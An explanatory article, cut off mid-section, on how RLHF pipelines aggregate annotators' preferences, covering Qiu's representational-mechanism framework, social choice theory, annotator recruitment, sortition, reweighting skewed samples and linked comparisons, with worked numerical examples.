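# Representational mechanisms for aggregating annotators' preferences over AI behaviour

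## What a representational mechanism is

A representational mechanism is a rule that makes decisions for a whole population based on a limited sample of its members' opinions. Each item in the sample is one person's answer to one question. In a jury trial, for example, a dozen people decide on behalf of a whole community. The idea comes from a framework that Tianyi Qiu proposed in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. CHAI's *Representative Social Choice*, a short notice of Qiu's paper, lists jury trials, indirect elections, legislation, corporate governance and the training of language models as settings of this kind.

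Language models fit the description because of how developers shape their behaviour. A company asks people which of two replies they prefer, then uses the answers to produce a model that replies to everyone. The mechanism is the process that turns these fragments of many people's preferences into one set of behaviours, whether or not anybody designed it as one.

### How a model learns from comparisons

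Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text more readily than it answers questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the untuned Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. So developers next train the model on good answers that people have written, to teach it to answer questions.

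Written answers are expensive, though, and for something like tact there is no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses such comparisons.

A representational mechanism begins with annotators, the people who give developers their judgements of model responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses only the prompt, the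 winning response and the losing response.

From many such records the developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that an annotator prefers one response depend only on its lead in score:

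P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

A lead of zero gives a probability of 50%, a lead of one about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

That 0.41 could mean that everybody slightly prefers the first response and sometimes picks the other by mistake, or that 60% of people firmly want the first and 40% firmly want the other. The usual interpretation is that everybody shares the slight preference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe standard practice as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. They grant that this has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree. Where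 people disagree, the same fitting procedure settles the dispute in a way nobody chose.

The last step changes the policy, meaning the model's probabilities of giving each response to each prompt. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit the reward model's errors. Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

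RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning on written examples and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He says RLHF is mostly used for style and for human preferences that are hard to quantify, and that it was also used in early work on making models both helpful and harmless. People are likely to disagree about these matters.

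### From full ballots to scattered answers

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group's differing preferences become a collective decision. Its modern form dates from the 1950s and the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. The textbook set-up, as in Stanford's *Aggregation*, has fixed lists of voters and alternatives, and every voter ranks all the alternatives. A social choice function takes the complete set of rankings and returns one winner, while a social welfare function returns a ranking for society as a whole.

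In this setting, the voting rule has every voter's complete ranking, such as a thousand voters' rankings of five candidates. The hard part is combining them. Different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, and Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no rule has every property on a short list of attractive ones.

A chatbot developer faces different conditions from those of an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. In RLHF, the alternatives are all possible prompts with all possible responses, which form an infinite space. Each annotator sees a small sample of it, few annotators see any given response, and nothing guarantees which annotators will judge which responses. The annotators also may not resemble the public. Picking a winner is not enough, because the reward model has to score responses that no annotator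 ever saw, much as if an election method had to rate candidates who have not yet stood.

Dai and Fleisig therefore changed the classical model by defining an alternative as a prompt together with its response, and by replacing the fixed list of voters with voters drawn from an underlying population. They also criticised RLHF research for focusing almost exclusively on generalising to new responses and neglecting how to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

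After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer, Freedman and ten co-authors made a broader case in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They asked who gets to judge a model's outputs, what criteria those people use, how developers combine the judgements, and how the judgements relate to people's actual preferences. Their discussion of the first question came close to the idea of a representational mechanism. Where it is infeasible to ask everyone an AI system affects, they wrote, one can try to pick a smaller group whose feedback yields nearly the same alignment as everyone's would. They suggested starting with research on citizens' assemblies and stratified sampling, and left open how to measure "nearly the same".

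The general view has since become more common. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites both papers as position papers for using social choice in alignment, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes current alignment pipelines as "at their core, preference aggregation systems". Qiu contributed a formal model that includes the sampling in the decision problem.

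### Qiu's definitions

In the model, an issue is a question to be settled, and every issue has the same number N of possible outcomes. There may be infinitely many issues. In training from human feedback, an issue can be "which of these two responses to this prompt is better?", so N is 2.

A salience distribution (Qiu writes "saliency") gives each issue a weight, and the weights add up to 1. An issue's weight is both how much the issue counts in judging the final decision and the probability that it appears in the sample. For a chatbot, one might set the weights by how often users send each kind of request.

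Each person in the population holds a preference profile, which is a ranking of the outcomes for each issue. When an issue has two outcomes, ranking them means choosing one over the other. The number of possible profiles grows quickly with the number of issues, from 8 for three two-outcome issues to more than a million for twenty. The preference specification gives the share of the population that holds each possible profile, and no mechanism has access to it.

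The mechanism receives a sample of individual-issue pairs. Each pair comes from a new draw of an issue from the salience distribution and a person from the population, and records that person's ranking on that issue. The sample doesn't identify people, so the mechanism can't distinguish between two people who give the same answer or link one person's answers on different issues.

The candidate space is the set of profiles that the mechanism may output. Classical voting theory has no such restriction across separate questions. It matters for language models because they use the same parameters for every prompt, so training that changes one reply tends to change others. Qiu's examples of such restrictions are tendencies from a model's earlier training, such as treating similar cases alike or falling back on a default, which limit what later training can produce. The restriction is also useful,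 because if every combination of answers were possible, a mechanism could not use people's answers on one issue to choose an answer on an issue outside the sample.

A representational mechanism is a function that takes any finite collection of individual-issue pairs and returns one profile from the candidate space. This is the only requirement, so a function can qualify without representing preferences well. For example, a function that ignores the collection and always returns the same profile is a representational mechanism.

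Qiu illustrates the candidate space with a jury deciding the cases of three defendants. The first is charged with a $5,000 burglary, the second with a $50,000 burglary, and the third with fraud. Each can be acquitted, given community service or sent to prison, so there are 27 possible combinations of verdicts. If the jurors rule out as unfair any combination that punishes the smaller burglary more harshly than the larger one, 18 remain.

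| Term | Jury | Training from human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | What should happen to this defendant? | Which of these two responses to this prompt is better? |
| Salience distribution | How much each case matters | How much each prompt matters, for instance by its share of use |
| Population | The community | The public, or everyone the model affects |
| Individual-issue pair | One juror's view of one defendant | One annotator's comparison |
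| Candidate space | Combinations of verdicts that the jurors consider fair | Patterns of behaviour that training can produce |
| Mechanism | The rule that turns the jurors' views into verdicts | Fitting the reward model and tuning the policy |
| Output | A verdict for each defendant | The trained model's preferred response to each prompt |

Neither column fits perfectly. Jurors hear all the cases and discuss them, so their views are not independent draws. Each annotator usually labels many comparisons. A policy assigns probabilities to responses, whereas a profile is a fixed ranking of outcomes, so no profile corresponds exactly to a model that answers one way 70% of the time.

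To compare profiles one needs a measure of how well each of them serves the population. With two outcomes per issue, Qiu's measure, the population utility of a profile C, is

U(C) = Σ (weight of issue i) × (share of people who agree with C on issue i)

where the sum runs over all issues (with infinitely many of them, an average under the salience distribution takes its place). It equals the chance that a person drawn at random, asked about an issue drawn by salience, agrees with the collective decision. With more than two outcomes a score for partial agreement replaces the simple match. Sample utility is the same thing computed on the sample, that is, the share of sampled answers that agree with C. The gap between the two is the generalisation error.

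This corresponds to the difference in machine learning between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. The resemblance is deliberate. An earlier conference listing of Qiu's paper was titled *Towards Representative Social Choice Using Statistical Learning Theory*. Statistical learning theory studies when a pattern fitted to a finite set of examples will hold for other examples. Qiu's proof for two outcomes starts with a population of one person. Every issue then has a right answer, a profile is a set of guesses, and population utility is the rate of correct guesses, so the standard theorems apply directly. To extend the proof to a divided population, Qiu splits each issue into two copies, one for each answer, and weights each copy by the share of people who give that answer. A question that divides people 60 to 40 becomes two questions with opposite right answers, and a profile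 must give the same answer to both. The theorems then apply to the divided population too, including those on how large a sample must be.

Social choice theory also had a forerunner. *Representative Committees of Peers* (2020) considers a population that would find constant referendums a burden and hands its decisions to a committee of its own members. It measures a committee by how many issues each voter disagrees with it on, so less disagreement means higher population utility, with every issue weighted equally. It compares the committee's results with a majority vote of the entire population on each issue separately, whereas the benchmark in Qiu's model is the best profile in the candidate space, which may be worse than the result of those majority votes.

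### Three requests

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model receives three kinds of request and can answer each with a more forthcoming reply, A, or a more guarded one, B.

| Request | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Want A | Want B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Medical question | 0.5 | A full answer | A referral to a doctor | 60% | 40% |
| 2. Political question | 0.3 | A stated view | Neutrality | 30% | 70% |
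| 3. Crude joke | 0.2 | The joke | A refusal | 60% | 40% |

Three letters then describe a profile: ABB means a full medical answer, political neutrality and no joke. Eight profiles are conceivable. Suppose, though, that training can produce only three, AAA, BBB and ABB. In this model a willingness to tell crude jokes and a willingness to take political sides come as a package, and the package comes only with full medical answers. The population utilities are:

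- AAA: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.51
- BBB: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.49
- ABB: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.59

ABB is the best available profile. It leaves out the joke that 60% of people want, because the only available profile that includes the joke, AAA, also takes political sides, which loses more agreement than the joke gains. A separate majority vote on each request would give ABA, with a population utility of 0.63, which is 0.04 more than ABB. ABA is outside the candidate space, so the developers could not close that gap even by asking everyone alive.

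A utility of 0.59 also does not determine who gets what they want. Suppose that 40% of people hold the profile ABB, 20% ABA, 10% BBA and 30% BAA, which matches the table. Under ABB, the 30% who hold BAA get the opposite of what they want on all three requests. Suppose instead that 30% hold AAA, 30% ABA and 40% BBB. This population also matches the table, but under ABB everyone gets what they want on at least half of the total weight. Population utility is 0.59 in both cases. The two populations cannot be distinguished from individual-issue pairs, because each pair holds a single answer. A developer who also records which annotator gave which answers could do better.

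The developers do not have the table. Say they collect ten answers, five on the medical question, three on the political one and two on the joke, and choose the available profile that agrees with the most answers. If the answers split about as the population does, with three of five for A on medicine, one of three on politics and one of two on the joke, ABB agrees with six answers and the other two profiles with five each, so the developers pick ABB. Now suppose one more person on the medical question wants a referral, so only two of the five want the full answer. Five people drawn from a population split 60 to 40 will include two or fewer from the larger side about one time in three. BBB then agrees with six answers, ABB with five and AAA with four, so the developers pick BBB. Its sample utility is 0.6, but its population utility is 0.49, the lowest of the three.

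## Choosing the population and drawing the annotators

Population utility is an average over people, so a developer has to decide which people count before it draws a sample. It could count only its own staff and train the model to do what they think best. It could count its users, who deal with the model's replies every day, or the citizens of one country, which has a census and established ideas about who may decide for whom. The widest choice is everyone the model affects, including people who never use a chatbot, such as a patient whose doctor consults one. Nobody keeps a list of these people to sample from.

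The choice of population can change which behaviour is best, even with perfect information. In the three-request example, the best available profile for the public was ABB, which stays neutral on politics and refuses the joke. Suppose the product's users are bolder than the public: 70% of them want the full medical answer (against 60% of the public), 55% want a stated political view (against 30%) and 70% want the joke (against 60%). For the users, AAA has a utility of 0.655 and ABB has 0.545. A developer that counts only users would therefore choose AAA, which states political opinions that 70% of the public does not want, and sampling more users would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

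### What annotators are for

Whom a developer should recruit as annotators depends partly on why it consults them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which developers rarely spell out. Under extension, annotators judge as the designers would if they had the time. Under evidence, they tell the designers something new, either about a fact, such as whether a dosage is right, or about what the community thinks, such as whether people would find a response offensive. Under authority, they decide on the public's behalf, and the developer has reason to accept their decision even where it disagrees.

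| Role | Whom to recruit | Is a representative sample necessary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | No, though a varied group may notice more kinds of harm |
| Evidence about the community's views | A cross-section, or unusually good judges of local opinion | Usually |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Yes |

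Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators. A representative sample would have worked against that aim. Coyne reads Anthropic's work from the same year as an example of evidence. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and chose them for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

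Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority, but a randomly chosen, representative panel might have some if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies with power over the government itself. This reply holds only if the company leaves the panel independent, and Coyne warns about companies that advertise public input while screening out annotators who disagree with them. Such a company keeps full control while shifting some of the blame for bad outputs. The public also never voted for the panel, so its claim to authority depends entirely on how the organisers drew it. A skewed draw therefore undermines that claim as well as adding error.

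Qiu's population utility fits two of these roles, polling the community and deciding on its behalf, because both are meant to reflect the public's actual preferences. Under extension, by contrast, the right answer is the designers' own, and disagreement among annotators is noise around it.

Coyne would give annotators different roles on different questions. They would have authority over political stances and provide evidence of community standards on offensiveness, while tone would be mostly up to the developer. In the three-request example, the political question would go to a representative panel and the joke to something closer to a poll. The medical request is mixed, since the accuracy of the answer is a factual matter but people can reasonably differ on whether to give it or refer the user to a doctor. Coyne therefore recommends separate annotation pipelines, but training may not be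 able to apply their results separately. If a model that tells the joke also takes political sides, the two groups' decisions conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that how to weigh them against each other is an open question.

### Contractors, panels and players

Many developers hire a pool of contractors, which can be very small. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, an average of nearly 1,500 each. Any taste those 115 people happened to share went into the data with no other annotators to offset it, and repeated answers from one person are less informative than the same number from many people.

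Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform supplied the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In each conversation, an annotator saw four responses, picked the best, and continued for two to four turns. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people divide on a single issue. Anthropic's data and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

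Zhang and colleagues built subsets of Community Alignment balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in all, but declined to call them representative. They used the word only for a separate survey of 15,000 people, for which the polling company YouGov matched each country's sample on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. The survey's respondents did not produce the dataset's 233,319 comparisons. The survey found that people within each of the five countries disagreed widely about the values they want in a reply, so a sample with the right number of Brazilians can still misrepresent what Brazilians want.

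An opt-in panel is a standing list of people who have signed up for paid studies, from which researchers fill quotas. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used one for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 English speakers through the company Prolific in late 2023. Each participant described their background and values in a survey, and most then held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something tied to their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and each conversation is linked to its participant's pseudonymous profile. The models are long out of date, but because the ratings are linked to people, researchers could study how the sample affects the results.

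For Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's census-matched samples, which fix the proportions of age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to stop any region from dominating. The two matched samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census data, and the whole dataset leans White, Western and educated. Matching on three traits also doesn't control the others, which depend on chance and on who joins Prolific. YouGov also sets quotas for education and region, which controls more traits but not all of them.

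Developers can also skip recruitment and record what users choose. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) collected 44,226 choices from 8,167 people playing six interactive story games. The sample includes only people who wanted to play, and it gives more weight to those who kept playing. A second problem is that the choices show what held a player's attention, and someone might pick the betrayal in a story without wanting a model that favours betrayal.

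The closest thing to a 2026 successor to PRISM and Community Alignment is *PLURAL*, which draws its people from an existing social science survey instead of recruiting annotators. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents in each of 20 countries, keeping the national proportions of sex, age and education. These respondents did not compare chatbot replies. Instead, the researchers used language models to turn each person's survey answers into everyday requests, each paired with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. PLURAL therefore has better coverage of people than the other datasets, but its preferences are model-generated guesses at what those people would have chosen.

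| Dataset | People | Where they came from | Preferences recorded | Average per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | Crowdworkers | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Opt-in panel with quotas | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Labelling platform | 233,319 | 65 |
| Rushes | 8,167 | Players of story games | 44,226 | 5 |
| PLURAL | 2,000 | National surveys | About 500,000, all synthetic | About 250 |

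### Drawing people by lot

A citizens' assembly begins with a lottery over the whole population. If everyone invited took part, each person would have the same chance of a seat, and the panel would tend to match the population on every trait, including traits nobody measured. But people can decline, and different groups agree at very different rates, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out, so a simple lottery yields a panel far from representative. Organisers therefore invite a large random sample, and an algorithm then picks the panel at random from those who volunteer, usually within quotas (*Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026).

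Suppose two groups are equally large, and 10% of the first accept an invitation but only 2% of the second. Ten thousand invitations bring in 500 volunteers from the first group and 100 from the second. To seat 50 from each, the organisers take one in ten of the first group's volunteers and one in two of the second's. Everyone invited then has a 1% chance of a seat, whichever group they belong to. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that brings these chances close to equal while respecting quotas on several traits. The algorithm uses each volunteer's probability of accepting, which can't be observed directly, so the paper estimates it from a real panel and public survey data.

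Some bias remains because quotas cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. The second group's volunteers are the 2% who said yes, and they may care more about politics or have more free evenings than the 98% who did not.

Most assemblies on AI are still pilots or proposals. *Federated Assemblies* (2024) mentions very large assemblies that Meta was piloting to gather public input on AI, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sketches a British assembly of 100 people, matched to the population on geography, age, gender, education and home ownership, to discuss the risks of AI persuasion. Members would hear from experts and deliberate. This format suits a few broad questions much better than 200,000 comparisons, and some projects instead ask a public panel to write principles for the model.

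### Does it matter who answers?

Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting small panels choose one model for everybody. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM's representative British or American sample. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average, and Kirk and colleagues measured how much various populations liked that model. Smaller panels more often picked a worse model. Panels drawn from one group tended to leave people outside it worse off, as the panels of American men did.

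In one American study, panels of 100 white people seemed to serve the population as a whole better than representative panels of 100 did, but to serve non-white people worse. A developer that looked only at average welfare would have preferred the all-white panel. No choice of panel could have pleased most people, because even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw.

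Those panels chose between finished models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through Prolific, and each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

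These effects are real but small. On toxicity, keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as using women's ratings instead of men's. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps raters who give high marks freely provide a weaker signal about what to improve. GPT-4o-mini scored the models by a single standard for all groups, so the experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model, but not whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

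Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on PLURAL data for each of five countries and compared its answers with independent measurements of national culture. The average error fell in every country, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). They also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. The trained model beat the original with probability 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan, but Brazil's 0.58 was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The comparison used the prompts on which the two models differed most, so the differences on ordinary prompts would be smaller. The five trained models also differed much less than the countries do, preserving only about 18% of the variation between countries.

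*Population Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, found no reliable benefit from training for a particular country. It scored how faithfully models represent surveyed populations. German fine-tuning improved the score in 18 of 48 comparisons for Germany (37.5%) and in 38.0% of those for other countries. Mexican fine-tuning improved it slightly more often for Mexico (also 18 of 48) than for other countries (32.3%), but most comparisons for Mexico still did not improve. The two papers differ in how they trained models and what they measured, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a model's average moved towards a country's average, which can happen even if the model misrepresents how people in that country differ. On the present evidence, changing the raters changes the model, but a developer can't assume that the new model better represents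 the group it consulted.

### Weighting a skewed sample

When a sample includes every group in the wrong proportions, survey researchers reweight it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, bring the standard method to training data:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but the first gives 800 answers and the second only 200. Of the first group, 70% want reply A, and of the second, 30%. The raw count is 560 plus 60 out of 1,000, so A appears to have 62% support. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the first group and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the second. Weighted support for A is

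(560 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5) / 1,000 = (350 + 150) / 1,000 = 50%

which is the true figure for the population. What looked like a comfortable majority was a tie.

The correction has a price. Half of the total weight now depends on only 200 people, so chance differences among them matter more. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative:

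(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

After weighting, the 1,000 answers the developer paid for give the precision of 640. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 3.9, which is worth accepting to correct a raw figure that was 12 points off. Precision falls quickly as the sample becomes more lopsided. With 980 answers from one group and 20 from the other, the effective sample size is about 78.

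Weighting also requires a record of each annotator's group, which an individual-issue pair does not contain. With that record, a developer can multiply each answer's influence in training by its weight or, as Eckman and colleagues did, duplicate answers from the under-represented group. They tested duplication on tweets labelled as offensive or not by simulated annotators, half of whom were more inclined to take offence. Classifiers trained on a skewed pool of annotators misjudged how many people would find a tweet offensive, and duplication brought their estimates in line with those of classifiers trained on a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, the benefit was unclear except on ambiguous tweets. These were small text classifiers, so the result may not transfer to chatbots.

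The simulation also favoured the method, because its annotators differed only by group membership. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting removes bias only to the extent that the traits used to set the weights predict the answers. Demographic traits may predict them rather poorly. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within a single group, such as women or conservatives, was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators also sometimes misreport their traits, so some of them are given the wrong weight.

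Weighting cannot correct for a group that the sample never reached. If all 1,000 answers come from the first group, the second group's weight is 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. The data then show that 70% of one half of the population want A but include no answers from the other half, so support in the whole population could be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

The same failure is harder to notice when a group is present but part of it is missing. Suppose half of the second group never joins online panels, and 50% of that half want A, compared with 30% of the half that does join. True support in the whole population is then 55%, but the weighted estimate stays at 50%, and more answers from the same panel only make that wrong figure more precise. PRISM has this gap for people who do not speak English. The only remedy is to recruit by another route, as in the surveys behind PLURAL, where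 trained interviewers questioned people face to face.

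## Choosing the questions and recording the answers

After choosing its annotators, a developer has to choose the prompts to show them. In the model Qiu proposed at CHAI, an issue's weight is also its chance of being sampled, so whoever picks the prompts also decides how much each issue counts. If half of the sampled answers concern medical questions, a rule that selects the profile with the most agreement gives medical questions half of the influence, whether or not anyone intended that.

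### Prompts as weights

If the prompt writers in the three-request example care more about politics than medicine and swap the weights of the medical question (0.5) and the political question (0.3), the utility of ABB becomes 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.61. The last column of the table uses another set of weights, with fewer political prompts and more jokes.

| Profile | Original weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Medical and political exchanged (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | Less politics, more jokes (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
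| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| BBB | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| ABB | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

People's opinions are the same in every column; only the weights of the questions differ. ABB is still the best profile after the exchange, but BBB rises from last place to second, and its distance from ABB shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. AAA beats ABB whenever the joke has more than twice the weight of the political question, so a developer using the last column would train a model that takes political sides against most people's wishes.

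Sampling prompts from a log of users' messages gives more influence to people who send more messages, and very little to rare requests. A request that makes up one in 10,000 messages has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 10,000. If the request is about suicide, the developer will probably want more answers than such a sample would provide. PRISM's prompts are skewed too, because its instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards values or controversy. That suits a study of disagreement, but everyday use of a chatbot probably involves less controversy.

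A developer can correct the balance of prompts by weighting them, as it would a skewed sample of people. If political questions should count for 30% but supply only 10% of the answers, each of those answers counts three times. This forces the developer to state its intended weights, which is useful in itself. Weighting can't correct for requests that never appear, so Qiu's definition gives every issue some chance of selection. The definition also uses a single set of weights for the whole population, so someone who only asks medical questions has the same formal stake in jokes as someone who constantly asks for them.

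### Linked and unlinked answers

Individual-issue pairs don't record who gave each answer. Suppose half of one population holds AAA and half holds BBB, while in another population nobody has a view and everyone answers each request by tossing a coin. In both, any single answer has a 50% chance of being A, whatever the request. Both populations therefore produce the same pairs with the same probabilities, so we can't distinguish the divided public from the undecided one, however many pairs we collect.

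The developer may want to treat these populations differently, even though all three available profiles have a population utility of 0.5 in both. For the undecided public, any of them will do. For the divided public, AAA gives half of people everything they want and the other half nothing, whereas ABB gives each half a utility of 0.5, one through the full medical answer and the other through political neutrality and no joke. A developer that cares about how the benefits are spread would choose ABB, or perhaps offer two versions of the model, but it first has to know that the public is divided.

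Keeping two answers from each person together is enough to distinguish a divided population from a group of coin-tossers. In the divided population, each person's answers to two different requests always match, while a coin-tosser's match half the time. The chance that ten coin-tossers all give matching answers is therefore 1 in 1,024. The developer can link the answers by assigning each annotator a random number, without using names.

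This test would miss a population in which all eight conceivable profiles are equally common and everyone holds theirs firmly, because answers to two different requests would also match half the time. To tell these people from coin-tossers, the developer has to ask the same person the same question twice.

### What a second answer adds

How many comparisons per person does a developer need? Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, answer this for a model in which preferences have a simple mathematical form. An embedding φ, a list of d numbers, represents each response to a prompt. Another list of d numbers, θ, represents a person's tastes. The person's utility for a response is θ · φ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The person prefers the first of two responses if

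θ · (φ₁ − φ₂) ≥ 0

One comparison shows which response the person prefers, but not by how much.

A developer can still recover the population's average tastes from one comparison per person. It chooses two responses whose difference φ₁ − φ₂ points in a random direction, then records that direction if the person prefers the first response and zero otherwise. For any one person, these records cancel out on average in every direction except along θ, which leaves θ scaled down by a known factor. Averaging the records over many people and undoing the scaling gives the average θ. Because utility is linear, a response's average utility depends only on the average θ, so the developer can choose the response with the highest average utility. The number of people required grows in proportion to d, and halving the error takes four times as many people.

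The way random comparisons divide a population does not always show how widely opinions of a reply vary. Ge and colleagues' counterexample is a population split between opposite tastes, which can be illustrated with two features, caution and length. In one population, half of people want cautious replies, half want the opposite, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about caution. Random comparisons divide both populations evenly. Yet a very cautious reply of medium length, whose average utility is zero in both, splits the first population sharply and leaves the second indifferent.

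A developer could now show each person two pairs of replies. In both pairs, the first reply is much more cautious than the second, but it is slightly longer in one pair and slightly shorter in the other. People who care only about caution choose the first reply in both pairs or in neither, while people who care only about length choose it in exactly one. Each pair on its own still splits both populations 50–50, so the developer can tell the populations apart only by keeping each person's answers together.

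Ge and colleagues prove that two linked comparisons per person are always enough to recover the spread, and that the number of people required grows only slightly faster than d. A developer could then score each response by its average utility minus some multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 0.5, a response with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 scores 0.2. It ranks below a less divisive response with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which scores 0.35.

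In principle, two linked comparisons per person are enough to determine the entire distribution of tastes, but the finer details may require an impossibly large number of people. For example, the fourth moment helps to distinguish a few extreme opinions from many moderate ones. The upper bound on the number of people needed to estimate it grows as the 14th power of d with two comparisons per person, and as the square of d with four. A better method might need fewer people.

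The alternative is to ask annotators whether they strongly prefer the first response. One answer from each annotator is then enough to identify the whole distribution, for almost any definition of "strongly". In the example, half of the first population strongly prefer the more cautious reply, while nobody in the second does. Many datasets already record preference strength. However, Ge and colleagues don't estimate how many annotators the method needs, and it only works if "strongly" means the same thing to everyone.

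These results are theoretical, and no experiments accompany them. They assume that utility is linear in the embedding and that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any direction it chooses. Real prompts cover a narrower range of directions, and how much one can learn from them is an open problem. If the assumptions hold, the choice of prompts no longer also has to set how much each kind of request counts. The developer can learn people's tastes from random comparisons, then apply them to whichever requests it considers important.

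The main results still hold when people's answers contain random errors, including errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, although noisier answers carry less information. But θ always has a length of 1, so the model gives everyone preferences of the same overall strength and leaves out people whose preferences are so weak that they answer at random.

### Are the answers preferences?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer without having a preference. Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. The 2026 paper sorts annotators' responses into four kinds.

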